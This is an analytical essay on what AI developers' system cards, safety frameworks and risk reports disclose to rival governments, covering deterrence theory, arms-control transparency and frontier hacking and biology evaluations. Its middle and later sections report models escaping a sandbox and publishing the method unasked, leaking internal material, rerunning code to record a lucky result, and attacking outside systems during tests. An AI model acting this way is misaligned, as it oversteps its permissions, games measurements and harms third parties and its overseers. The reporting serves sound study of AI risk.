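# What Commercial AI Transparency Already Reveals to Foreign Governments

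## What does a government want to know about a rival's AI, and why does it matter who learns it?

Corporate disclosure about artificial intelligence is the information that AI developers publish or file with regulators about their own systems, such as safety test results, the dangers they watch for and the precautions they take. Some of it is voluntary, and some is required by laws such as California's SB 53. Companies write mostly for customers, researchers, journalists and officials at home, but foreign governments can read much of it too. It gives them evidence of how far another country has advanced in a technology that Washington, Beijing and Moscow all regard as critical.

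Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the leading AI systems. In the nuclear arms race, states ran the weapons programmes, so a rival had to spy on a state to learn about its bomb. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, hold the comparable knowledge about AI, and they all have commercial reasons to talk about what they have made.

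Rivals tend not to distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the American government can buy what AI companies make, as it has begun to do through military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that an adversary may assume close links even where few exist. They cite Chinese military researchers who wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go-playing program, and treated a private firm's success as an extension of American state power. In China, close links are official policy. Under a strategy called military-civil fusion, Beijing encourages the armed forces to work more closely with civilian firms, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that private companies have won most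 of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the Chinese military.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. SB 53 counts a model as frontier if its training compute, the number of computing operations used to train it, exceeded 10^26. A company that releases such a model usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. A shorter version is often called a model card. A safety framework is a published policy for the company's models in general. It names the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what the company will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards.

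Internal use means a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, inside the company. It matters because the public sees models late. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition while its release was still months away. Open-weight models are at the other extreme, since anyone can download and run their trained parameters. A foreign government can test these models itself and has little need to rely on the developer's claims.

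### The fear of a rival's breakthrough

A government that believed a rival was months away from an overwhelming advantage would have a reason to act before the rival gained it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, bases its strategy on that reason. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state with sole control of such a system could invent weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. It expects rivals, unable to rely on a promise of restraint, to spy on the project and, if it came close to succeeding, disable it with cyberattacks or strikes on its datacentres. Since each side can foresee this, each has a reason not to make the attempt. The paper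 calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name "intelligence recursion" as the trigger for sabotage. They use the term for AI research and development that runs without people, as distinct from research in which AI helps them. They think sabotage is feasible because the datacentres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories guard their secrets badly, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

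Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see reasons to doubt that an attack would come so readily. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not end a programme. Above all, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Rendall and his co-authors do not rule out an attack, however. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk again if it were evident that the other side's leading AIs were going through an "intelligence explosion", with each generation speeding up the making of the next. If they are right, a company's own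 announcement could raise the risk of an attack by making such an explosion evident.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold also objects that MAIM works only if each state can follow the other's progress, and he doubts that either can. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for dominance, or it might miss a powerful new model design. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility affects any race to superintelligence, with or without their strategy, and that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. This seems a fair defence of MAIM as a policy. But they accept that states with poor visibility may escalate early or by mistake, which is the point that matters most for disclosure.

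*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be far less stable. Estimates of the danger differ widely, and nobody has direct evidence to settle the disagreement. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang near the high end and a group around the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette near the low end.

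Even at the low end, though, the belief that AI could give a decisive advantage can do damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever arrives first will hold an overwhelming and lasting lead. This explains the interest in reassurance, which means convincing a rival that one is not about to gain or use a decisive advantage, so that it has less reason to strike first. Patell and Guest think complete reassurance is very hard to give. But an adversary will probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course for one, and whether it would use one to destroy other states. Given this doubt, modest reassurance might be enough to keep the adversary from going to war.

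### Why openness is dangerous too

Information that reassures a rival can also help it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so rarely agree to limit weapons when a deal would leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of cheating cannot be the whole answer, because a state could always prove its good faith by letting inspectors in.

In their model one state might arm in secret while the other watches. The watched state keeps to a deal only if

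δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the incentive to cheat, where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, G is the gain from being newly armed rather than returning to a world without a deal, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose, where S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and τ is the chance that the watcher catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. τ has to be higher when the gain from cheating is larger.

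That sets a minimum level of transparency. There is also a maximum, because inspectors see more than they came to check. Above it, the watching state learns so much about the other's weak points that it would do better to attack or out-arm the other than to keep the deal. A deal that depends on inspection is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, and they show that without it the two states could always strike a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

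In negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each needed to check the other's compliance without exposing too much about their own weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place. Moscow refused, believing that the inspectors would use them to study Soviet weapons in general, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans asked for access to a single production plant and a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. This arrangement might have missed some cheating, but both governments judged that it would detect enough without revealing much else, and they signed.

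Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reporting as a form of openness, with the same hazard, since readers may infer things that the report leaves out. They argue that the trade-off is worst when a military capability closely resembles a civilian one and when other secrets sit next to what is being inspected. It is mildest when civilian firms own the sites and a free press already covers them. American AI meets both of the conditions that ease the trade-off, but also both that worsen it. The same model can write commercial software and probe a foreign network for weaknesses, and the people and machines that could prove a project harmless also hold what a competitor would like to copy.

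### Five kinds of fact

A government wants to know five things about a rival's AI: what the models can do, how their makers built them, how much computing power supports them, how fast AI is speeding up AI research, and what the state or its armed forces do with the results. Information about each can reassure, alarm or help a competitor to different degrees.

Test results, the core of a system card, rarely show anyone how to build a model, though competitors do learn from them that a given ability is achievable. A rival government is reassured if a model fails at hacking and alarmed if it succeeds. Either way, the government's assessment is uncertain, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues call existing assessments imprecise and often off target, and warn that two sides may reach different conclusions about the balance of power and go to war, each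 expecting to do well.

Knowledge of how a company made its model mostly helps a competitor. This includes the algorithms, the network design, the training data and, most valuable of all, the weights (the model's trained parameters). Arnold's favourite example is R1, the model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its developers said clever algorithms were one reason it cost much less than American frontier models. A rival government would be reassured to know that a laboratory had no such algorithms, but the laboratory could hardly prove this without opening its methods to inspection.

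Computing power is the best candidate for a disclosure that reassures rivals safely. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyberweapons because warships are large physical objects that nobody mistakes for civilian ones. Datacentres are also large, but military and civilian ones are harder to tell apart. A competitor can learn little of use from a figure for total training compute, and a rival can roughly check the figure against buildings and power lines. The figure can still mislead, as the cloud service and R1 examples show.

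The two theories disagree about the effect of revealing where datacentres are. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that peace holds when rival projects stay visible and vulnerable to each other. In Coe and Vaynman's model, information that makes an attack easier gives the watching side a reason to break the deal. Whether openness about datacentres is stabilising therefore depends on whether the possibility of sabotage restrains states or tempts them to attack.

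Evidence that AI is accelerating AI research mainly alarms rival governments. Hendrycks and Khoja say states should resort to sabotage if a rival reaches recursion, in which AI improves AI, and even sceptics think an attack is plausible if an intelligence explosion is visible. Alarm can also do harm without an attack. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of whether states would accept a halt to superintelligence, treats knowing too much about a rival's progress as an information hazard, because a state that feels the other close behind or just ahead may skimp on safety to win. Proof that people still direct the research would be calming, but outsiders can't easily tell whether AI is assisting researchers or replacing them. Companies also have every reason to keep their best research tools to themselves.

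Military and state use of AI bears on a government's intentions. If a government could convince a rival that it would not turn its AI against that rival's survival, little else would matter as much. Company documents are poor evidence of this because the state makes the decisions. The Jamestown Foundation studied Chinese military adoption through procurement contracts and research published by military institutions. Patell and Guest do include one company-level measure among their options, which is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave. They acknowledge that any such signal is limited, because a country's behavior today may be a poor guide to how it would behave with far more power, and because leaders and their aims change.

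### Three audiences

The same fact about an AI system has different uses depending on who learns it. The public needs enough information to hold a company to account, which seldom includes how to build its models. But foreign ministries and intelligence services can also read anything published for citizens at home.

Companies can tell a friendly regulator more in confidence than they publish. The EU Code of Practice works partly this way, and *The Hidden AI Frontier* recommends something similar for the United States, where the government would require companies to tell it more about their internal models and would help protect those models from theft. Confidential reporting reveals less to a competitor than publication does, if the regulator keeps its files secure, but it doesn't reassure a rival who never sees them.

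Reassuring a rival directly requires something closer to the missile-plant sensor, which answers only one question. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving a third party full access and having it reveal only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party, and a government that suspected it of bias would have little reason to let it in.

Arnold's own proposals show how badly the needs of these audiences can conflict. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) sorts models by danger. Companies would publish a little about low-risk models. Transparency would be mandatory for the middle group, but the state would enforce secrecy about weights and novel algorithms. The most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, would become state secrets. These priorities make sense against espionage. But his critique of MAIM, published eight days later,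 warns that superpowers unable to see each other's progress might attack by mistake, and a frightened rival would most need to see the models that his scheme would hide most thoroughly.

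## What do system cards tell a foreign reader, and what do they leave out?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a long *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided to hold back. The company gives the model's skill at hacking as the main reason. It offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) lists Microsoft and Apple among these partners. Anthropic also says in the card that its own safety framework did not require it to hold the model back.

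The Mythos Preview system card makes a good test case because foreign governments had little else to go on. Officials can open an account and try out most commercial models, but Mythos Preview had no public accounts. Without spying, an analyst abroad could learn about its capabilities only from the card and a technical blog post published with it.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Of the five kinds of fact a government wants about a rival's AI, the card contains the most about the model's abilities, and most of the alarming material concerns hacking. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public set drawn from hacking competitions. The model solved every puzzle in all ten attempts, and the company concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative. CyberGym, a harder test, has 1,507 tasks drawn from real open-source software. In each, the model gets a general description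 of a known flaw and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the tasks with a single attempt at each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

A third test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser and that the next version fixed. Anthropic gave the model being tested 50 groups of crashes, with five attempts at each, and asked it to turn one into a working attack. The set-up left out some of the browser's defences. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded twice in several hundred tries. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, nearly always using the same two bugs, and it still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those two.

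Outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name in its section on cyber tests, tried something closer to a real intrusion. They tested the model in cyber ranges, practice networks with weaknesses like those of real companies. It was the first model to finish one of them, a simulated attack on a corporate network that the testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own. It failed on a range that simulated industrial control equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program contained.

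A defence ministry would read the model's failures as closely as its successes. The failures offer only weak reassurance about power stations and factories, because the model's performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could produce. The testers therefore called their results a lower bound. However, the test ranges had no active defenders, so the results may overstate how well the model would do against a defended network. An analyst can say with some confidence that attacks on weak networks have become easier. For strong networks, the best evidence is Anthropic's separate report that the model found zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and browsers with very little human steering.

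In biology, Anthropic separates help with known weapons from help with new ones far worse than any past pandemic. More than a dozen specialists explored whether a version of the model without its safeguards could help someone plan a catastrophic attack, and they scored its help from 0 to 4. The median score was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. In a second trial, biologists with PhDs wrote a protocol for a difficult but already published laboratory procedure. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 errors serious enough to ruin the result, out of 18 possible, while those using Opus 4.6 made 6.6. None produced a complete protocol. The model did better on a design problem that the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics had given to 57 skilled people since 2018, with an average score in their top quarter. Anthropic judged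 that the model could not enable new weapons, and it put filters in place to block help with known ones.

The card also compares Mythos Preview with its American competitors. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, Anthropic lists it at 77.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 57.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2%. A ministry can see from one table which laboratory is ahead and by how much, though it should read the table with some care. On a mathematics olympiad, the card lists Opus 4.6 at 42.3% and Mythos Preview at 97.6%, but the independent site MathArena had measured Opus 4.6 at 47%, so the gain was slightly smaller than it looks.

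### How fast the research is moving

The card also covers in some detail the most alarming of the five subjects, AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic used to test its models on a group of engineering tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do much to accelerate research. Mythos Preview exceeded top human performance on all of them. In one task, it made a program for training language models run 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. Technical staff who answered a survey estimated that AI made them roughly four times as productive. Anthropic also combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score, which had lately been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the point chosen as the start of the faster trend.

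The company nonetheless concluded that the model was not automating its research. Staff used the model every day and did not find it close to replacing a researcher, especially a senior one. In one example, it reran identical code about 160 times, trying to get a lucky measurement to record as a new best. Making individuals faster also does not speed up progress proportionally, because testing good ideas at scale still takes computing power. Anthropic estimated that the gain in individual productivity would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of progress. The steep rise in the capability score came from particular advances by human researchers. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly.

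Anthropic calls that last point its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly, because the details of the advance are "research-sensitive". This is the transparency-security trade-off in a commercial document, since describing the discovery would reassure a foreign government but would also give competitors the information they most want. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail. They resemble the third party that Coe and Vaynman propose, except that they are not accountable to the Chinese government.

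Anthropic holds its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. An anxious reader could fairly take that admission as the main finding.

### Safeguards, accidents and the state

Parts of the card fit none of the five kinds well because they concern how safely Anthropic handles the model. The company monitors the partners' traffic for three grades of possible misuse, from clearly prohibited work such as writing computer worms to ordinary searches for vulnerabilities. It does not block the partners, since they need these abilities for defence, but plans to block prohibited uses once it sells models this strong to the public.

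It also reports a few dozen significant incidents during the developer's own use of the model, nearly all with earlier versions. One version broke out of a locked-down computer during a test, as instructed, then posted details of the method on obscure public websites without being told to. Another put internal technical material on a public page. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A new 24-hour safety review came first, but the worst behaviour emerged only after internal use had begun.

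A foreign intelligence service learns from these pages that Anthropic's staff were giving a powerful unreleased model wide access to internal systems. It also learns which kinds of check had missed the model's misbehaviour. It learns little that would help it break in, because Anthropic describes the failures but gives few details about the systems.

A reader learns much less about the American state's use of the models. In its account of outside testing, Anthropic says that government organisations examined the model for risks including cyberattack and loss of control, but it doesn't name the organisations or say whether any of them went on to use the model.

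### What the September cards added

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) alongside the model on 3 September. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, this means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and devise new attacks across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Five months earlier, the testers of Mythos Preview had confirmed only that it could attack weakly protected networks. The two companies used different tests, so the difference isn't a measured trend, but any defence ministry would take it seriously. OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and as below High in AI self-improvement.

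Both companies reported results on a virology test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, on which specialists average about 22%. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% and Astra 55.8%. But Astra refuses many biology questions, so its score partly reflects how often it refuses. OpenAI therefore also publishes a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raises Astra's score from 55.8% to 63% on the virology test, and from 63% to 90% on a test of practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down. The two scores give a foreign reader a range, sometimes a very wide one, for what Astra could do without its safety training.

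OpenAI was more forthcoming about its own security. It tightened the controls on its internal work after earlier OpenAI models, working on hard hacking problems, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It now encrypts saved copies of Astra, monitors all work in which the model uses tools, and alerts people who can shut that work down. It also paused any work that did not meet the new rules. A rival government can learn from this that theft has become harder and that OpenAI had found its earlier controls inadequate.

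The Astra card also contains results from a foreign government. Britain's AI Security Institute put the model in simulated hacking contests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which may have affected its behavior. Other governments can infer from these results that Britain had privileged access to an American model.

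Statements in system cards let an outsider rank a company's models without using them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers a single model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A government that tests the public version will therefore underestimate what the company has, but it can learn this from the card. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that this newer model was no more capable overall than the existing Fable 5.

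### What the cards leave out

The training section of the Mythos Preview card is about a page long. Anthropic trained the model on a private mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It removed duplicates and filtered the material. It then trained the model further to fit the constitution, a published account of how Anthropic wants its models to behave. OpenAI's section on Astra is three short paragraphs, one of which is about how to compare scores. The company says it used diverse, filtered datasets and taught the model to reason before answering through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

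OpenAI set this pattern in March 2023 with its GPT-4 technical report, which said it would not describe the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data composition or training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models, without indicating how much each mattered. It also promised to share more with outside parties who could advise it on whether the benefits of further openness outweighed the drawbacks. Three years earlier, its GPT-3 paper had included nearly all of the same details about that model.

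| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Mythos Preview (2026) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Training compute | about 3 × 10^23 operations | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Data | five named sources and the share of each | public and licensed data | web pages, public and private datasets, synthetic data | "diverse datasets" |
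| Method | long technical account | next-word prediction, then human feedback | pretraining, then training to fit the constitution | reinforcement learning to reason |

The entries for the two 2026 models come from the cards' training sections, neither of which explains the gaps. In 2023 OpenAI thought it owed readers an explanation, but by 2026 it had become normal to leave out training details.

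Training compute, in the second row, is the figure companies could most safely disclose to reassure a rival. Unfortunately, they leave it out along with the real secrets.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere compile, measures how much AI companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after release. Ten companies averaged 37 in the first edition, in 2023, and the average rose to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor et al., 2025) found that it had fallen back to 40. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each, and the large frontier developers scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people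 use the models after release and what effects that use has.

The fall is probably somewhat smaller than it appears, because the researchers changed some of the questions and assessed several companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, for the first time. The index also does not measure how useful the disclosures are to a rival state. IBM is highly open, but its models are far from the frontier. Anthropic's 244 pages on Mythos Preview contain almost nothing about data or compute, but they are far more useful to a foreign analyst than IBM's disclosures.

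### Results without recipes?

System cards generally report a model's results without explaining how to build it. Nobody could rebuild Mythos Preview or Astra from their cards, but the distinction between results and methods is not always clear.

Anthropic's explanation for its steepening trend is one example. The company meant to reassure readers that AI was not improving itself, but it also told every competitor that human researchers, without much help from AI, had found something large enough to speed up a leading laboratory's capability gains. A rival that had planned to spend the next year automating research or building a bigger datacentre has some reason to put more people onto finding the same thing, even though it doesn't know what to look for.

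Reported results alone give a foreign laboratory some help. A laboratory whose best model keeps failing at a long, multi-stage task cannot easily tell whether it is missing an idea or just needs a somewhat better model. Once a competitor reports success, that question is settled, and managers can justify the expense of continuing.

Test designs reveal more, because they give others a target. CyberGym is public, so any state laboratory can aim for 83% and measure how far short it falls. The Firefox test uses an old version of the browser that anyone can download, and Anthropic describes the set-up in enough detail for a competent team to build something similar. Anthropic also identifies benchmarks that have become too easy, so others don't have to find this out themselves. Since it says few benchmarks remain at the level of Mythos Preview, others benefit from knowing which ones it still finds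 useful.

Information about training also appears in passages about other subjects. Anthropic dropped one benchmark from the Mythos Preview card because it had found many of the test's images in the training data, mostly through textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of web documents. That is more specific than anything in the card's section on training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrected an earlier statement and disclosed that the company had trained the model on both public parts of ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. The scores came from a separate set it had not trained on.

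The sections on safety describe methods too. To watch for cheating during the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 summarise several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour, and researchers read the summaries. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which helped to raise the share of attacks it resisted from 96.2% to 99.8% when malicious instructions were hidden in documents. Any laboratory could adopt either method, and since both make models easier to control, their spread is arguably good, even among rivals.

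This information is of very little use to a laboratory far behind, because it lacks the chips and the people to act on hints. A laboratory only a few months behind gains more. Companies know this and screen what they publish. For instance, Anthropic illustrated one of the model's mistakes with a case involving a tutorial on moving optimisations from graphics processors to another kind of chip, but blacked out the passage on what its production models use.

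### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A foreign analyst also has to ask whether the figures are honest. A company selling a model benefits from making it look strong, and calling it dangerous can help advertise it. OpenAI put Astra's Critical rating at the top of both the system card and a separate *Safety overview* (2026). In the overview, the sentence just before the rating calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release, Ars Technica left open whether the claim was true.

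Outside tests help to settle such doubts. The finding about the corporate network supports Anthropic because the testers ran the test themselves, although the reader has only Anthropic's account of it. The outside evidence is less favorable to OpenAI. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent in the world and also the best aligned, meaning the one that best keeps to what people intend. In one of its own tests, OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the assigned task in very hard hacking puzzles, and Astra attacked none of them. In the British institute's simulations, which the same card reports, Astra attacked outside targets in about one run in eight when the instructions did not mention the internet. The two tests differed, and OpenAI cautions that its own result does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

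Companies have reason to understate a model's abilities when they judge whether it crosses a threshold, because crossing one brings expensive safeguards and attention from regulators, and may also frighten a foreign government. The judgement calls in the Mythos Preview card mostly favour finding that the model falls short. Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading of its rule about new biological weapons, Mythos Preview and many other models already give "significant help". It argues that the rule was meant to catch something much more serious and says it will probably rewrite the rule.

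It seems to have done so. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of a later Anthropic card, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company narrowed the rule from significant help in general to a model that can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. He calls this harder test a weakening of the safety framework, and complains that the card presents the change as a clarification while the framework itself calls it a revision. Anthropic had given notice of its intentions, but a foreign reader who tracks these verdicts from card to card could still mistake a change in the rule for a lack of progress in the models.

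Outsiders can correct an inflated benchmark score by running the test themselves, but no foreign government can repeat the assessment behind the finding that Mythos Preview does not automate research. Anthropic says this finding rests on a qualitative judgement by one senior official, who formed it by talking to staff and watching them work.

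## What do safety frameworks and risk reports reveal about unreleased models?

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model to customers. Safety frameworks and risk reports also cover models that a company has not released and may never release. These documents matter most to a government that fears a sudden breakthrough, because one would probably happen inside a company months before anyone could buy the result.

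### How a private test becomes a public signal

Outsiders see little of a company's testing, but they can read its safety framework, which sets capability thresholds in advance. When the company later announces that a model has or hasn't crossed one, they know roughly what the tests found.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of twelve safety frameworks compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Its two main levels are High and Critical. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, while one rated Critical needs them during development, so OpenAI has to judge early whether a model is Critical.

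OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, which was still unreleased. The tests were only a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. A foreign ministry therefore learned of the result almost as soon as OpenAI's own managers did. But "cannot rule out" is vague, so the ministry could not tell whether OpenAI was nearly certain of the rating or merely cautious.

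OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's hacking abilities on 1 September, with evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have been trained on some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led trials, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full privileges on a hardened operating system.

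Anyone tracking the dates could also estimate OpenAI's pace. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, so it moved up a level in about seven months. This measure is crude because the levels are broad and OpenAI's own staff decide when a model reaches one. OpenAI was more guarded about its commercial plans. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it declined on 1 September to say when Astra would be widely available. It launched the model two days later.

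Companies also disclose when a model has not crossed a capability threshold. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found that the model did not have CB-2 capabilities, which concern new weapons. It also judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, a stronger model.

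To use that verdict, a foreign government has to follow changes in the definition. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by METR, set its upper threshold at substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", which any defence ministry would have understood and could have applied to particular neighbouring states. The newer threshold, whose loosening Mowshowitz criticised, is about replacing scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant help to relevant attackers but still finds that they fall short of the new threshold, so "not CB-2" is much less reassuring than it sounds.

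### How far the frameworks differ

None of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey comes from a Chinese company. Nine are American, and the others belong to Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. As of December 2025, the Chinese government could therefore read the thresholds at which most leading American developers consider a model's capabilities dangerous, while the US government had nothing similar from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

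The lines themselves vary a good deal, as METR's excerpts show:

| Company | Most severe biological or chemical threshold | Automated AI research among the risks it tracks? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme | yes |
| OpenAI | an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can carry out the whole process when connected to equipment | yes |
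| Microsoft | meaningful help to an expert developing a highly dangerous new threat, or much lower barriers for an unskilled person making a known one | yes |
| Meta | a group with extensive resources can speed up work on a new agent | no |
| G42 | help for someone with introductory biology, or the design of more damaging weapons | no |
| Cohere | no capability threshold | no |

Similar terms can mean different things in different frameworks. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who would probably count as medium-skilled in Microsoft's framework. The right-hand column matters more to governments worried about a breakthrough. Only six of the twelve companies list automated AI research as a risk, and neither Meta nor xAI is among them. If either company automated much of its research, its framework would not require it to disclose this.

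*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and the criteria are demanding for such a young industry.

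All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and the thresholds in their frameworks often rely on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Most companies also use phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over important steps such as pausing development. So a foreign reader who learns that a model has crossed a threshold often can't predict what the company will do next. Companies have also weakened some commitments without publishing a clear record of the changes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

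### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its policy says these reports will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones. In its report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two models, Model 1 and Model 2, that were more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff heavily used Model 2, the stronger of the two. Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview.

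This partly closes the gap that AI Frontiers described, in which the public learned about a model's abilities months after the company had them. A rival government now knows that the best American model is not on sale, roughly how much better it is, and that its makers use it to write software and generate training data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has no current plans to release Model 2 and says it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. The rival government therefore does not know whether Model 2 is a step towards something much bigger or a side project that turned out well.

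In its August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that a model would misuse its access to an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", after several of its models had attacked outside systems during tests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, concludes that nearly all of it was meaningfully new and that much of it was information Anthropic had no duty to disclose. He adds the condition that the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

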